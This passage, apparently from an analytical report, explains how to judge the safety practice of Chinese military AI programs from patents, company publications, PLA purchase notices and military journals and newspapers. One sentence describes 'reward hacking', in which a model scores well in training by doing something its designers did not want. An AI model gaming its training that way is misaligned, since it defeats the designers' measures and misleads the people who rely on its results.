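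The application does not show whether the institute built the model, whether it worked, or whether any unit has it. Haver does not vouch for such technical claims and warns that developers have reason to exaggerate. Even with a purchase notice from November 2024, Reuters could not find out whether the PLA ever received the pack-hunting robot dogs it had sought, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

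Patents are a poor place to look for missing safeguards. An applicant has to claim something new, and a routine check by a human analyst is not new. Careful and careless institutes would both leave it out, so its absence is almost no evidence either way. A safeguard that does appear in the claims is stronger evidence. If an institute tries to patent a step that blocks an attack order until two officers confirm it, its engineers have at least thought about the problem and spent money on it.

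A patent's later history can add a little evidence. Owners must pay yearly fees to keep a patent, and lapses are public, so a patent still in force after eight years probably covers something its owner values. The inventors may also later publish a paper about field trials. However, both China and the United States can keep patents on sensitive military inventions secret, so the public ones are a filtered sample.

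### When laboratories publish less

Military programs increasingly build on commercial models, such as DeepSeek's in China and Google's at the Pentagon, so what the companies publish is now part of the evidence. Some have begun to share less. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size, training data or hardware, citing competition and safety. AI Under Heaven notes that Alibaba kept Qwen-3.7 closed after years of releasing models for anyone to download.

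The evidence on safety is mixed. Thorbecke's count of 857 Chinese model releases comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at nine companies. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only nine of the releases had published safety results at or before launch and 813 had none, though it adds that the companies may have tested in private. Yet the number of Chinese safety papers is growing. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the outside assessment that DeepSeek commissioned, was done on terms that may compare well with American practice. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and agreed its fee beforehand, and DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the findings.

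For the United States, Arb Research listed 21 notable safety outputs from Anthropic in 2025, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. The list is a selection, so it doesn't show whether the companies publish more or less than they used to.

Selective publication distorts the shares that the coding procedure relies on. Suppose a laboratory publishes 100 papers a year, 10 of them on safety, and then starts withholding 50 papers on training methods. Its safety share doubles from 10% to 20%, although its conduct has not changed. If it also withholds the tests in which its models did worst, the share falls and the remaining papers look reassuring. The analyst should therefore report the number of papers beside the share and, if the share rises while the total falls, suspect secrecy before greater care.

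Commercial secrecy also undermines Flerov's inference. When American physicists stopped publishing on fission, they had no product to protect, so a weapon was the obvious explanation. A company that stops publishing on a training method today is most likely hiding it from other companies.

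## Reading military procurement records

An army that wants to buy from companies it does not know has to tell them what it wants, so its purchase notices are often franker than its other documents. They also reflect what the army does more closely than research papers do, because a buyer who writes a requirement into a contract expects to pay for it.

### What the notices contain

The requests that PLA units publish may announce a planned purchase, invite bids in an open tender, or ask for price quotations. A detailed request may give performance figures, and it sets a deadline and conditions for bidders. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues collected exclude companies less than three years old.

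Analysts look for testing requirements mainly in requests for bids, and use award notices to find out who won the work and for how much. Award notices usually give both, and often list up to three bidders.

The PLA probably publishes so much because it wants new suppliers. China's state-owned defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the technology for intelligentization. The government's military-civil fusion policy encourages the armed forces to buy from civilian companies, and a young software company has few other ways to learn what the PLA needs. Probasco and colleagues think this explains why units publish specific requirements even on subjects as sensitive as tracking satellites and attacking computer networks.

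The search for newcomers also limits what outsiders can see. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) notes that companies that do well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only contracts. A unit might buy a trial version through a public contract and the version for daily use, where testing matters most, through an invitation-only one.

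### The Georgetown studies

Most of what outsiders know about these records comes from Georgetown's CSET, which has published three main studies of them.

| Study | Records | Period | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) | 343 AI-related equipment contracts, out of more than 66,000 purchase records | 2020 | About 1.9% of public PLA contracts involved AI or autonomy; 273 suppliers |
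| McFaul and colleagues (2025) | 2,857 AI-related award notices | 2023–2024 | 1,560 winners; $535.5 million in the 2,090 notices with a price |
| Probasco and colleagues (2026) | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | 2023–2024 | Many small budgets; deadlines often three to six months away |

In the 2021 study, CSET estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The priced awards in the 2025 study total about $268 million a year, roughly a sixth of that. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is an estimate of all spending and the other a sum of published prices, but the gap suggests that the public notices cover only a small part of what the PLA buys.

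For the two later studies, the researchers searched the notices for AI-related Chinese terms and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge which notices qualified. In the 2025 study, a person decided cases where the keyword search and the model gave different results. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes data collection, drones, and hardware that might run AI, but excludes medical systems.

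McFaul and colleagues looked mainly at suppliers. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. State-owned companies won larger contracts, averaging about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for companies without reported state ties. The average across all priced notices was about $256,000.

Probasco and colleagues looked at PLA procurement requests, which ranged from translation software to systems for finding submarines. They did not count the requests by technique or military task, because many were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. They also did not count how many contained testing requirements.

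Together, the studies cover roughly three times as many requests as awards, but this ratio does not show how often the PLA bought what it asked for. A unit may publish several notices for one purchase, first announcing its intention and then inviting bids. The award data also lack a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023.

### Coding a request for testing requirements

An analyst interested in safety practice can check each request for five features and compare the results with the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), written for the government teams that test American military AI. The last column of the table gives the guidebook's advice on each feature.

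| Feature | Full mark | Half mark | American advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | Limits on both missed detections and false alarms, under stated conditions | A single accuracy figure | Choose measures that match the mission, and check the worst cases as well as the average |
| Test dataset | Data that the contractor has not used in training | Test data that the contractor makes and keeps | Set aside data that nobody uses to train or tune the model |
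| Acceptance trial | A trial in realistic conditions that the system must pass | A bare mention of acceptance | Test the whole system, including the people who use it |
| Independent tester | A named body outside the contractor | Buyer's staff watch the contractor's test | Give outside testers their own test data |
| Human override | A command that stops or disengages the system | A display that keeps a person informed | Make sure operators can detect unintended behaviour and deactivate the system |

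A request that doesn't mention a feature gets no mark for it. If the buyer put the technical specification in a separate file that the analyst hasn't seen, the analyst should record "unknown". Acceptance gets a half mark, which is deliberately hard to raise, because Chinese contracts commonly provide for *yanshou* (验收), or acceptance, which may mean only that someone checks that the goods arrived.

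The analyst should draw a random sample from requests for systems that could hurt someone if they failed, such as target recognition or drone control. A sample of all "AI-related" requests would include cameras and data storage. Two readers should mark each request separately, as with research papers. As a partial precedent, the 2021 study used an AI research assistant to check its sorting of the 343 contracts into seven categories, according to CSET's news roundup *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat*.

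As with safeguards in patents, the presence of a safety feature is stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful command requires a stop function in 40% of its requests for drone software and a careless one in 10%. An analyst who starts at even odds and finds this requirement in a request should raise the probability that the command is careful to 80%. An analyst who doesn't find it should lower the probability only to 40%, because careful commands often leave it out too.

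They may leave it out because they rely on training. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the PLA is teaching officers to notice when their own AI gives bad advice and to overrule it. An officer can ignore a recommendation on a screen without special software, but can stop a swarm in flight only if the drones accept the command. Probasco and colleagues mention a request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Their summary includes no stop command, but it describes what the system could do, so a reader would need the full request to know whether it includes one.

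### The face-recognition error limit

Some of the most precise requirements in the 2026 study are for face-recognition cameras, apparently meant mainly for guarding military bases. Buyers wanted an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and they wanted the cameras to identify a person from a side view of the face at an angle of 60 degrees with up to 97% accuracy.

These figures state a condition, the angle, and would earn a full mark for accuracy if they limit both false alarms and missed detections. But the wording leaves that unclear. "Up to 97%" makes little sense as a requirement, since a camera that was right half the time would satisfy it. The Chinese text may set a minimum that the English summary obscures. "Erroneous capture" could mean that the camera matches a face to the wrong person, or that it photographs something that is not a face.

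If an error means a wrong match, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million takes about 30 million independent trials with no errors. In general, *n* trials without an error show, at that confidence level, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Nobody could run 30 million trials at a gate with live visitors, but a laboratory could compare stored photographs. Pictures of about 7,750 different people make 30 million pairs, although pairs that share a face are not fully independent. The contractor could run the comparisons quickly, so the figure is credible as a laboratory result, but it may not hold for tired soldiers in bad light.

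The limit is also less strict than it looks. In another request, a buyer wanted room to store at least five million faces. A system that compared each visitor with five million stored faces, and wrongly matched one pair in 10 million, would make half a false match per visitor on average. About 39% of visitors who were not in the database would match someone in it (1 − e^−0.5). It is unknown whether any unit combined these two requirements, but a coder who gave full marks for the one-in-10-million limit alone would miss this problem.

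The Pentagon's guidebook gives a similar example of a hypothetical chemical weapons detector. If the contractor's payment depends on catching every attack, developers will train the detector to sound the alarm too readily, and soldiers may find it unusable. An accuracy threshold is therefore evidence of care only if it fits how people will use the system. The buyers of the base cameras seem to have partly considered this, since they thought about difficult angles. Another buyer wanted cameras that could resist attempts to fool them. But these requirements mostly protect the base from intruders, and developers can take great care over them without considering that a guard might detain the wrong person.

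### Benchmarks for detecting deepfakes

In another request, the PLA sought software to detect deepfakes (videos or images in which AI has altered or invented a person). It asked for four detection models and three benchmark datasets for measuring how well such models work.

The benchmarks are a good sign. A buyer who only wanted software to show a superior would have little reason to pay for three sets of test data. The PLA could also reuse them to compare products from other companies. They also suggest that the buyer did not expect one test to be enough.

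But the same contractor would apparently supply both the models and the tests. It could tune its models to the benchmark, knowingly or not, and report scores that the models won't match in practice. As a precaution, according to the Department of Defense, developers commonly set aside 10 to 30% of their data for testing, and outside testers may keep a further set of their own. The PLA could likewise make a fourth dataset that the contractor never sees. A request would not necessarily mention it, so the deepfake purchase gets half a mark for test data and "unknown" for an independent tester.

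### Testing tools bought separately

Some units buy testing as a separate product. McFaul and colleagues list an award of almost $700,000 to Northwestern Polytechnical University for the "Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to build a verification environment and software for analysing uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. McFaul and colleagues think this work was probably meant to help assess how robust certain systems are.

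These awards weaken the argument from omission. If a unit buys a drone controller under one contract and a test environment under another, a coder who reads only the request for the controller will wrongly conclude that nobody planned to test it. The PLA can also test models with commercial tools. Defense One describes a product from the Chinese company RealAI that automatically generates inputs meant to fool a model and checks how the model responds.

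An award's title alone can be misleading. Tsinghua University won a contract for software that generates virtual targets to confront AI on uncrewed aircraft. McFaul and colleagues suggest that it could help test the targeting systems of drones. It could equally help the PLA design decoys to fool enemy drones, which Defense One describes as a priority in Chinese military training. If the two uses are about equally likely, the award should hardly change an analyst's view of safety practice.

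Who wins a contract also matters. Rainbow UAV Technology, a state-owned maker of military drones, won a contract to develop performance measures for sensors on its own Rainbow-4 drone. The company knows the aircraft better than anyone, but it has an interest in measures that make the drone look good. A university that does not build the aircraft would be more independent, unless it hoped to win the same buyer's next contract.

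Even a clear purchase of test equipment could mean either that the command is careful or that it had no such equipment until then, as PLA authors' complaints about missing test standards would suggest. Purchase notices in the dispute over the Wuhan virus laboratory are ambiguous in the same way. A series of purchases is better evidence, because a unit that buys test equipment, then replacement parts, and later an upgrade is probably using it.

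### Short schedules and prototypes

Short deadlines are the feature of the PLA's requests that looks most like carelessness. Many buyers wanted the finished system within three to six months of signing the contract. One could easily infer that a supplier with three months to deliver will skip testing.

A short trial period limits what testing can show. Suppose a contractor spends two months building a target-recognition system and one month on trials, with 50 trials a day. Even if the system never failed in 1,500 trials, the contractor could claim with 95% confidence only that it fails less than once in 500 uses. That may be enough for a translation tool, but it would not be enough for a system that proposes thousands of targets a week.

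Probasco and colleagues prefer to read the short schedules and small budgets as signs that the PLA is trying out many prototypes without expecting every one to succeed. They also found no requests for major weapons systems, which fits this explanation. If they are right, each project is itself a kind of test. A unit that spends $200,000 to find out in six months that an idea does not work has behaved more cautiously than one that commits to a large system for ten years.

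The prototype explanation does not fit every request. One buyer wanted more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of smart translation glasses. That is too many for a prototype, although these are mature products that the supplier may have tested long before the sale. A three-month deadline for a system on that scale would be worrying, particularly if the request included no trial.

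For small projects, the schedule alone is almost useless as evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of a careless command's small software contracts last six months or less, against 60% of a careful command's. A short contract then has a likelihood ratio of 1.17, which raises an analyst's estimate that a command is careless from 50% to 54%.

Orders placed after the prototype are more informative. If a unit orders the same software for many other units a few weeks after the prototype was due, there was little time to study how it performed. A careless command might do this in 25% of cases and a careful one in 5%. That ratio of 5 would raise the same analyst's probability that the command is careless from 50% to 83%. To find such cases, the analyst can search for later notices with the same system name, buyer or supplier. The search will often fail, partly because the later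 order may go through an invitation-only contract, so finding no follow-up order is only weak evidence that none was placed.

Prototypes also need testing. The Department of Defense wants testers involved from the earliest experiments, because some problems become expensive to fix later. One is "reward hacking", in which a model learns to score well in training by doing something its designers did not want. A PLA team that tested its prototype carefully would therefore have some record of failures, even without a formal acceptance trial. That record would stay with the unit and the contractor, so outsiders would learn of the failures only if an engineer described them in a journal.

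### A fair comparison with the United States

The Pentagon's guidebook is detailed, but it shows only what American officials recommend. Comparing it with Chinese purchases would favour the United States by measuring its advice against China's practice. All the requests in the 2026 study predate the guidebook, so American buyers did not have it at the time. The Department of Defense notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that there was no AI-specific guidance for buying major weapons systems.

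A fair comparison would use Chinese and American requests from the same years for similar systems, coded with the same scheme. But American requests may be deliberately vague. The Department of Defense warns its buyers that public requests can show adversaries where American AI is weak. It suggests publishing only general requirements and moving the details to closed meetings or classified requests. If an analyst found fewer testing requirements in American notices, the reason might therefore be secrecy rather than less testing.

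Some vagueness may reflect good practice. The department cautions that fixing the evaluation criteria too early can interfere with the repeated cycles of building and testing that machine learning needs. A request with no accuracy figure could come from a buyer who has not thought about accuracy or from one who plans to set the figure after the first trials. The analyst could try to tell them apart by looking for other signs of planning, such as a schedule with several rounds of tests or a clause that gives the buyer access to the training data. The guidebook emphasizes this access because testers who cannot see the training data have to test more and learn less.

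American officials also want to buy faster. Probasco and colleagues cite the PLA's short schedules as a reason for Washington to reform its slow purchasing system. An analyst who counts a six-month deadline against a Chinese command should count it equally against an American one, and should also count the four-day integration of Gemini against the Pentagon.

### Records that others cannot check

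The notices exclude classified purchases and, in this collection, major weapons systems, so they leave out most of what an outsider would want to know about the most dangerous programs. They also can't show whether a purchase was delivered or used. McFaul and Bresnick warn in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the records do not support comprehensive claims about the PLA's adoption of AI.

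Translation adds another source of error. GPT-4.1-mini translated the notices into English, and the researchers checked a subset. For the 2026 study, they also consulted the Chinese originals of the requests they analysed. Even so, *mubiao jiance* (目标检测) appears as "object detection" in a list of search terms from the 2025 study and as "target detection" in the 2026 study, which warns that the term may refer to ordinary surveillance. A requirement to test "target detection" on a drone sounds like preparation for a strike, while "object detection" could mean avoiding trees. Anyone who applies the coding scheme should work from the Chinese text.

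The most serious problem is that other people cannot inspect the evidence. Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual requests, explaining that the documents are sensitive and no longer online, but they invite readers with questions about sources to contact them. *Harnessed Lightning* was easier to check because its raw award data were posted publicly on GitHub. CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) describes the newer collection as an "in-house dataset".

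Readers can still catch mistakes in the published numbers. McFaul and colleagues report that AI-related awards rose 16%, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, but the increase is 20%. This error is harmless, and anyone can correct it because both counts are in print, but nobody outside the team can correct a misread accuracy requirement this way.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an October 2025 study by the Jamestown Foundation, partly confirms these findings. It drew on a PLA procurement platform and found dozens of notices from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. McFaul and Bresnick describe similar requests from 2025, including one from a unit in Anhui Province for a system to train cyber specialists. Because two groups found the same kind of notice, the collection as a whole is very unlikely to be wrong,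 but this does not confirm the face-recognition figures or any other single quotation. The three CSET studies should not count as three independent sources either, since they come from the same research centre and two of them share a collection method.

The missing requests may have expired, or the PLA may have removed them because they revealed too much. If it removed only sensitive notices, later collections will make its buying look less sensitive than it is. As with journal searches, the analyst should keep dated copies, and can also check each month which notices are still online. After a year or two, the pattern of removals would be evidence about what the PLA wants to hide. A second team could also label the requests in the saved copies to see whether it reaches the same result.

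## Reading military writings on reliability and human control

Chinese officers and engineers use textbooks, newspapers and journals to discuss whether officers trust the systems they will use and who should answer for the systems' mistakes. Purchase notices seldom contain this information. Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, explains that much of this discussion is open because an army that is changing how it fights needs its officers to argue about equipment and tactics, and they can do so only in open publications. Foreign readers can follow the discussion, but they have to work out whose view each text represents.

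### Whose view a text represents

Mattis recommends guidelines from CNA, an American research organisation, for judging how authoritative a Chinese military text is. The most authoritative books tend to list principal editors and an editorial committee instead of named authors, because several PLA departments have agreed on the text. An article signed by one colonel usually gives only that colonel's opinion. Readers easily make this distinction with publications from their own country. When the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly printed *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), by a Japanese colonel, American readers would not have taken it for Pentagon policy.

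| Kind of text | Examples | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and official textbooks | *Science of Military Strategy*, *Science of Campaigns* | What the PLA teaches its officers | Mostly older than the AI boom, or secret |
| Official newspaper | PLA Daily | Positions that the military leadership is willing to print | Slogans, and no criticism of the top leader |
| Military and defence-industry journals | National Defense Technology | Which problems specialists see | Authors may lack influence or access to secret work |
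| Individual officers | Commentaries, interviews, social media | Which ideas are in circulation | Some authors write propaganda or promote themselves |

The most authoritative PLA texts contain the least about AI. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, treats the *Science of Military Strategy* as the benchmark and prefers the 2013 edition because the 2020 one mostly repeats earlier thinking. *Science of Campaigns*, the PLA's main textbook on conducting operations, dates from 2006, before the PLA took up intelligentization. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, issued trial guidelines on joint operations that take account of intelligent and unmanned weapons, but the PLA has not released the full text. PLA participants in an unofficial dialogue suggested to Morris that no new edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*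 is coming.

The PLA has also withdrawn its air force and navy newspapers from public access, and it appears to have withdrawn its leading theory journal, China Military Science. In February 2025, China's internet regulator issued rules that forbid people to post undisclosed military information online, including information about weapons development and testing. If fewer articles on testing appear after that date, the rules are a more likely cause than a decline in testing.

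Most of the evidence on AI therefore comes from journals and the PLA Daily. Mattis warns that their authors often describe what the PLA wants as if it already existed, so a sentence such as "the operator supervises the swarm throughout" may describe a plan. He adds that many officers who write for the public work in propaganda. Others are self-promoters who speak only for themselves, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*. But an engineer who complains in a minor journal that a detector fails in fog may know more about the detector than any editorial committee, though the complaint doesn't show how the generals will respond.

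### Complaints in the journals, 2020 to 2022

Bresnick's study of 130 articles, 59 of them on obstacles, is the best record of what Chinese specialists wrote about military AI in those three years. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies. Because these journals are for Chinese specialists, Bresnick doubts that the writers deliberately misrepresented the technology.

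He lists 20 examples of doubts about whether AI systems deserve trust. Eight concern explainability, meaning whether people can understand why a system reached its answer. Four concern predictability, three reliability, two controllability, two robustness and one bias. These are selected examples, so the counts do not show how common each worry was. One author warns that algorithms nobody can explain would be a risk in nuclear command or early-warning systems.

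Other complaints are about specific reasons a system might fail. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy write that some military data exists only on paper. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises are less intense than combat, so a model trained on exercise data may behave differently in battle. Authors also complain that testing is expensive and warn that it can be dangerous. Some want standard datasets for evaluating AI-guided missiles. Others want engineers to test each drone alone and then in a swarm, because drones that work separately may fail together.

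The same articles contain an argument for less human control. Many authors fear that jamming and weak radio links will cut drones off from their operators. Some conclude that China should build better links, others that the drones need more autonomy. So an author who is sincerely worried about reliability may still recommend a weapon that operators can't call back.

Bresnick searched for titles and abstracts that paired AI with "weapon", "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" or "strategic stability", and these terms influenced what he found. A search for "strategic stability" is bound to find authors who worry about escalation, while a paper on why a vehicle detector fails might use none of these terms. The study is good evidence that such worries exist in journals close to the PLA, but not of how widespread they are.

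### Reading a recommendation as an admission

Chinese authors can damage their careers by criticising the PLA openly, so some write only about what China ought to do. Bresnick treats such recommendations as evidence that the author thinks the PLA falls short. Under this rule, "China should set standards for testing drone swarms" is evidence that the author thinks China lacks adequate standards.

A call for standards is some evidence that none exist, but it is weaker evidence than an open complaint. Authors may call for standards because none exist, because the existing ones need work, or because articles in their field usually end with recommendations. As a rough illustration, an author might call for standards 80% of the time if the PLA had none and 40% of the time if it had some. That is a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise an analyst's belief that standards are missing from 50% to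 67%. An author might plainly state that no standards exist 20% of the time if the PLA had none and 1% of the time if it had some, so that statement would raise the same belief from 50% to 95%.

Authors may also gain from the remedy they recommend. In one article that Bresnick cites, the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry association writes that Chinese sensors are much worse than the best foreign ones and asks the state to fund sensor companies. He may be right, but he would have a reason to write this even if the gap were small. A test engineer who calls for new test ranges has a similar interest.

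Applying the rule to American texts shows its limits. The Pentagon's guidebook on testing AI recommends many practices, such as setting aside data that nobody uses for training. It would be absurd to read this as an admission that no American program sets test data aside, and equally absurd to conclude from Chinese recommendations that no PLA unit tests its drones.

A recommendation is stronger evidence that something is missing if it is specific and if unconnected authors repeat it for years. Analysts can also check later whether the recommendation stops appearing once it is met. If authors stop calling for a standard for underwater drones soon after China publishes one, their earlier calls probably did mean that the standard was missing.

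### Self-criticism from the top

The PLA Daily often criticises the PLA bluntly, though one would expect it to be the most cautious source. *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (Blasko, 2019) reports 557 appearances of five stock criticisms in the newspaper's articles from 2006 to 2018. The best known is the "Five Incapables", the charge that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected.

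Blasko, a retired US Army officer who served as an attaché in Beijing, argues that these criticisms are not a trick to make foreigners underrate the PLA, because soldiers study them in compulsory political sessions and Chinese publications in English seldom carry them. The argument is strong, since a government trying to mislead Americans would want them to read the material.

The number of articles is less informative, because once the leadership has approved a slogan, editors repeat it and commanders cite it to justify their plans, as they did for 17 large exercises in 2016. The 163 articles that mention the "Five Incapables" are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to 163. Specific admissions are more informative. For example, after his unit lost an exercise in 2018, the commander of a battalion with the newest Chinese tanks explained that they had studied what older tanks could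 do but did not fully understand the new ones.

Blasko uses the slogans to argue that China's leaders doubt the PLA could beat a modern enemy. The slogans also matter for human control, which protects people only if the human in charge is competent. If some commanders cannot judge a situation without AI, they will struggle to notice when the AI is wrong. The criticism has continued since Blasko wrote. Geopolitical Futures' *China's Military Self-Critique* describes a PLA Daily essay that admitted "profound deficiencies" in joint operations.

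### What the journals worried about in 2024 and 2025

A more recent review from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). It covers more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, with the research articles drawn from 16 journals. The shortage of realistic data was still a leading complaint in these writings, but the writers now also discussed problems that arise when officers use AI every day.

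Some writers worried about hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. Some feared "information cocoons", in which officers see only the explanations their AI system offers. Others pointed out that AI makes mistakes no person would make, which users may miss because they can't imagine them. Researchers at the PLA's Army Research Institute published a framework for rating how vulnerable its various AI systems are. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that models cannot take responsibility for actions, so users must understand the models' limits and units must settle who is accountable.

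This is more practical than much of what Bresnick found, and the framework comes close to describing safety practice. But it can improve safety only if the PLA applies it and acts on the ratings.

Wang and colleagues found little about AI escaping human control, escalation, or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested in these risks or may not appreciate them, may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or may leave them to civilian specialists.

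Judging by the earlier record, lack of awareness is the least likely reason. Takagi read all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that the PLA Daily published in 2023, 132 of which dealt with intelligentization. The writers openly discussed unmanned weapons getting out of control, unintended first strikes, and crises that move too fast for political leaders. PLA officers are unlikely to have forgotten these risks within months.

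Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of journals. Many of the 16 in RAND's study are technical, such as *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, and publish articles about algorithms. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes extensive Chinese writing on how AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. Some of the articles it cites come from journals of international affairs, which fits the idea that researchers outside the military cover such topics. But Wang and colleagues also searched the PLA Daily and state television, so the PLA may really have become quieter about these subjects. The RAND team could also often read only abstracts, and would have missed a warning in an article's last paragraph.

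### Counting promises in the PLA Daily

*China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) is the largest study of PLA Daily. Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist in Tokyo, collected more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He used keywords to select about 57,000 that concern AI, command or Party control, then searched their full text for particular claims, such as that the final decision, or responsibility for it, belongs to a human commander.

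| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Assertions per 100 AI articles | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.3 times |

Most of the rise in assertions of the commander's authority comes from the growth in AI coverage. At the 2018 rate, the newspaper would have printed about 117 in 2025. Articles that link AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, and the share of them affirming that authority hardly changed. The figures therefore don't show that the PLA has become much more concerned about human control.

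A keyword search might also count an article that describes another army's "human-in-the-loop" rule as a Chinese promise. Someone could check for this by reading a random sample of 60 of the 153 articles. If all 60 made the promise, the error rate would very probably be below 5%.

Because the Central Military Commission owns the newspaper, Lim treats the promise as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to, not of whether anyone believes it. This is right, since a careless army would print the same words. The promise is mainly useful as a baseline, because after eight years of repetition a sudden change of wording would be a sign that policy had changed.

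The promise of "final authority" is also narrower than it sounds. Lim notes that PLA Daily writers describe a progression from humans approving each action, to supervising, to standing aside, with commanders delegating limited autonomy and keeping the power to intervene. A commander could keep "final authority" in this sense while a drone picks its own targets inside a zone the commander has chosen.

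### The missing link between purges and data

On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced that it was investigating two of its most senior officers, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Only one of the six men Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 remains. Lim argues that such purges make officers afraid to report bad news, and that this will damage AI. A decision aid that uses reports on readiness, supplies or personnel will take in any falsehoods they contain. Systems that rely mainly on sensors, such as those that detect submarines, are much less exposed to this problem.

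PLA Daily writers discuss both halves of this problem. Lim found about 340 articles that connect AI with data quality or training data, rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The phrase "data fabrication" appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But he found no article that connected political pressure to misreport with the corruption of data that military AI would use. His searches with several combinations of terms found only civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation and technical flaws.

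Lim gives two readings of this silence. The weaker is that officers may see the problem but cannot publish it, because that would mean writing in the Commission's own newspaper that its chairman's purges encourage lying. The stronger is that nobody in the institution has made the connection. Lim writes that it is impossible to tell from open sources which is true, and he does not rely on the stronger reading.

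A simple calculation supports his caution. Even if officers had seen the problem, the chance of the newspaper printing it might be only 1%. The probability of silence would then be 99% if they understood the problem and 100% if they did not, so silence is almost worthless as evidence of ignorance. The leadership certainly knows that false reporting happens. Disciplinary rules that the Commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results".

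Lim thinks the weaker reading is damaging enough, because an army that cannot name a problem in its press cannot debate it or train against it there. He is right about open debate, which is how one unit learns from another's mistakes. But engineers can fix part of the problem without mentioning the purges. They could compare a unit's readiness reports with data from its vehicles and call the work "data quality". Technical journal papers on such cross-checks would be better evidence of what the PLA is doing than the newspaper's omissions.

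### When words and purchases differ

The PLA buys AI decision aids while articles in its newspaper, the PLA Daily, insist that commanders are irreplaceable. Lim reports that Bresnick and two colleagues argued in Foreign Affairs in March 2026 that China's leaders may turn to such tools to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim replies that the PLA Daily contains almost no support for this idea, and that leaders who pursue it are imposing it on an institution that has publicly argued the opposite.

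The purchases alone don't establish a conflict. The newspaper's writers want AI to process information and offer options, which is what a decision aid does. A PLA that meant to keep commanders in charge would buy these tools, and so would a PLA that meant to replace them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Stronger evidence of a conflict would be a unit asking for software that sends orders to weapons without anyone's approval, or filming an exercise in which no officer confirms a strike. The pace of work would matter too, because an officer who must review 120 proposed targets an hour has 30 seconds for each, and approval may become a formality regardless of what the newspaper publishes.

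Such evidence would prove that the printed promise is a poor guide to conduct, but not why. Leaders may have made the promise to reassure people and never meant to keep it. Units may be breaking a rule that leaders want to enforce, which would point to weak inspection. The newspaper may lag behind a change of policy, or the promise may cover headquarters but not weapons in the field. The analyst could narrow down these explanations by checking which body signed the purchase, whether the promise came before or after the purchase, and whether anyone was punished.

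In one project, the PLA's practice matches its stated policy, at least by the researchers' account. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that researchers at the PLA's National Defence University had built an AI "commander" and given it supreme authority over virtual forces in computer war games. According to Chen, who wrote the article, they confined it to a laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. This is a case of containment, but the project also gives the PLA practice with the kind of AI command it promises not to use. The article also notes that drones and robot dogs at the front are gaining more freedom to move and fire, while people keep command at headquarters.

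Judging the gap also requires knowing what AI the PLA actually uses. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, and describes AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect. Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, but only concepts for using it to speed up targeting decisions.

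### Russia's concept and its military journals

In 2022, Russia's armed forces adopted a "concept" for developing and using weapons with AI. Russia mentions this document in a 2025 submission to the United Nations but quotes none of its provisions. The submission lists ways of controlling such weapons: limits on targets, duration and area; tests in real operating conditions; trained operators; and the means to intervene and deactivate the weapons. Some of these probably come from the concept, but Russia does not say which. Because the submission was written for foreign governments, it is weaker evidence of Russian rules than the concept itself would be.

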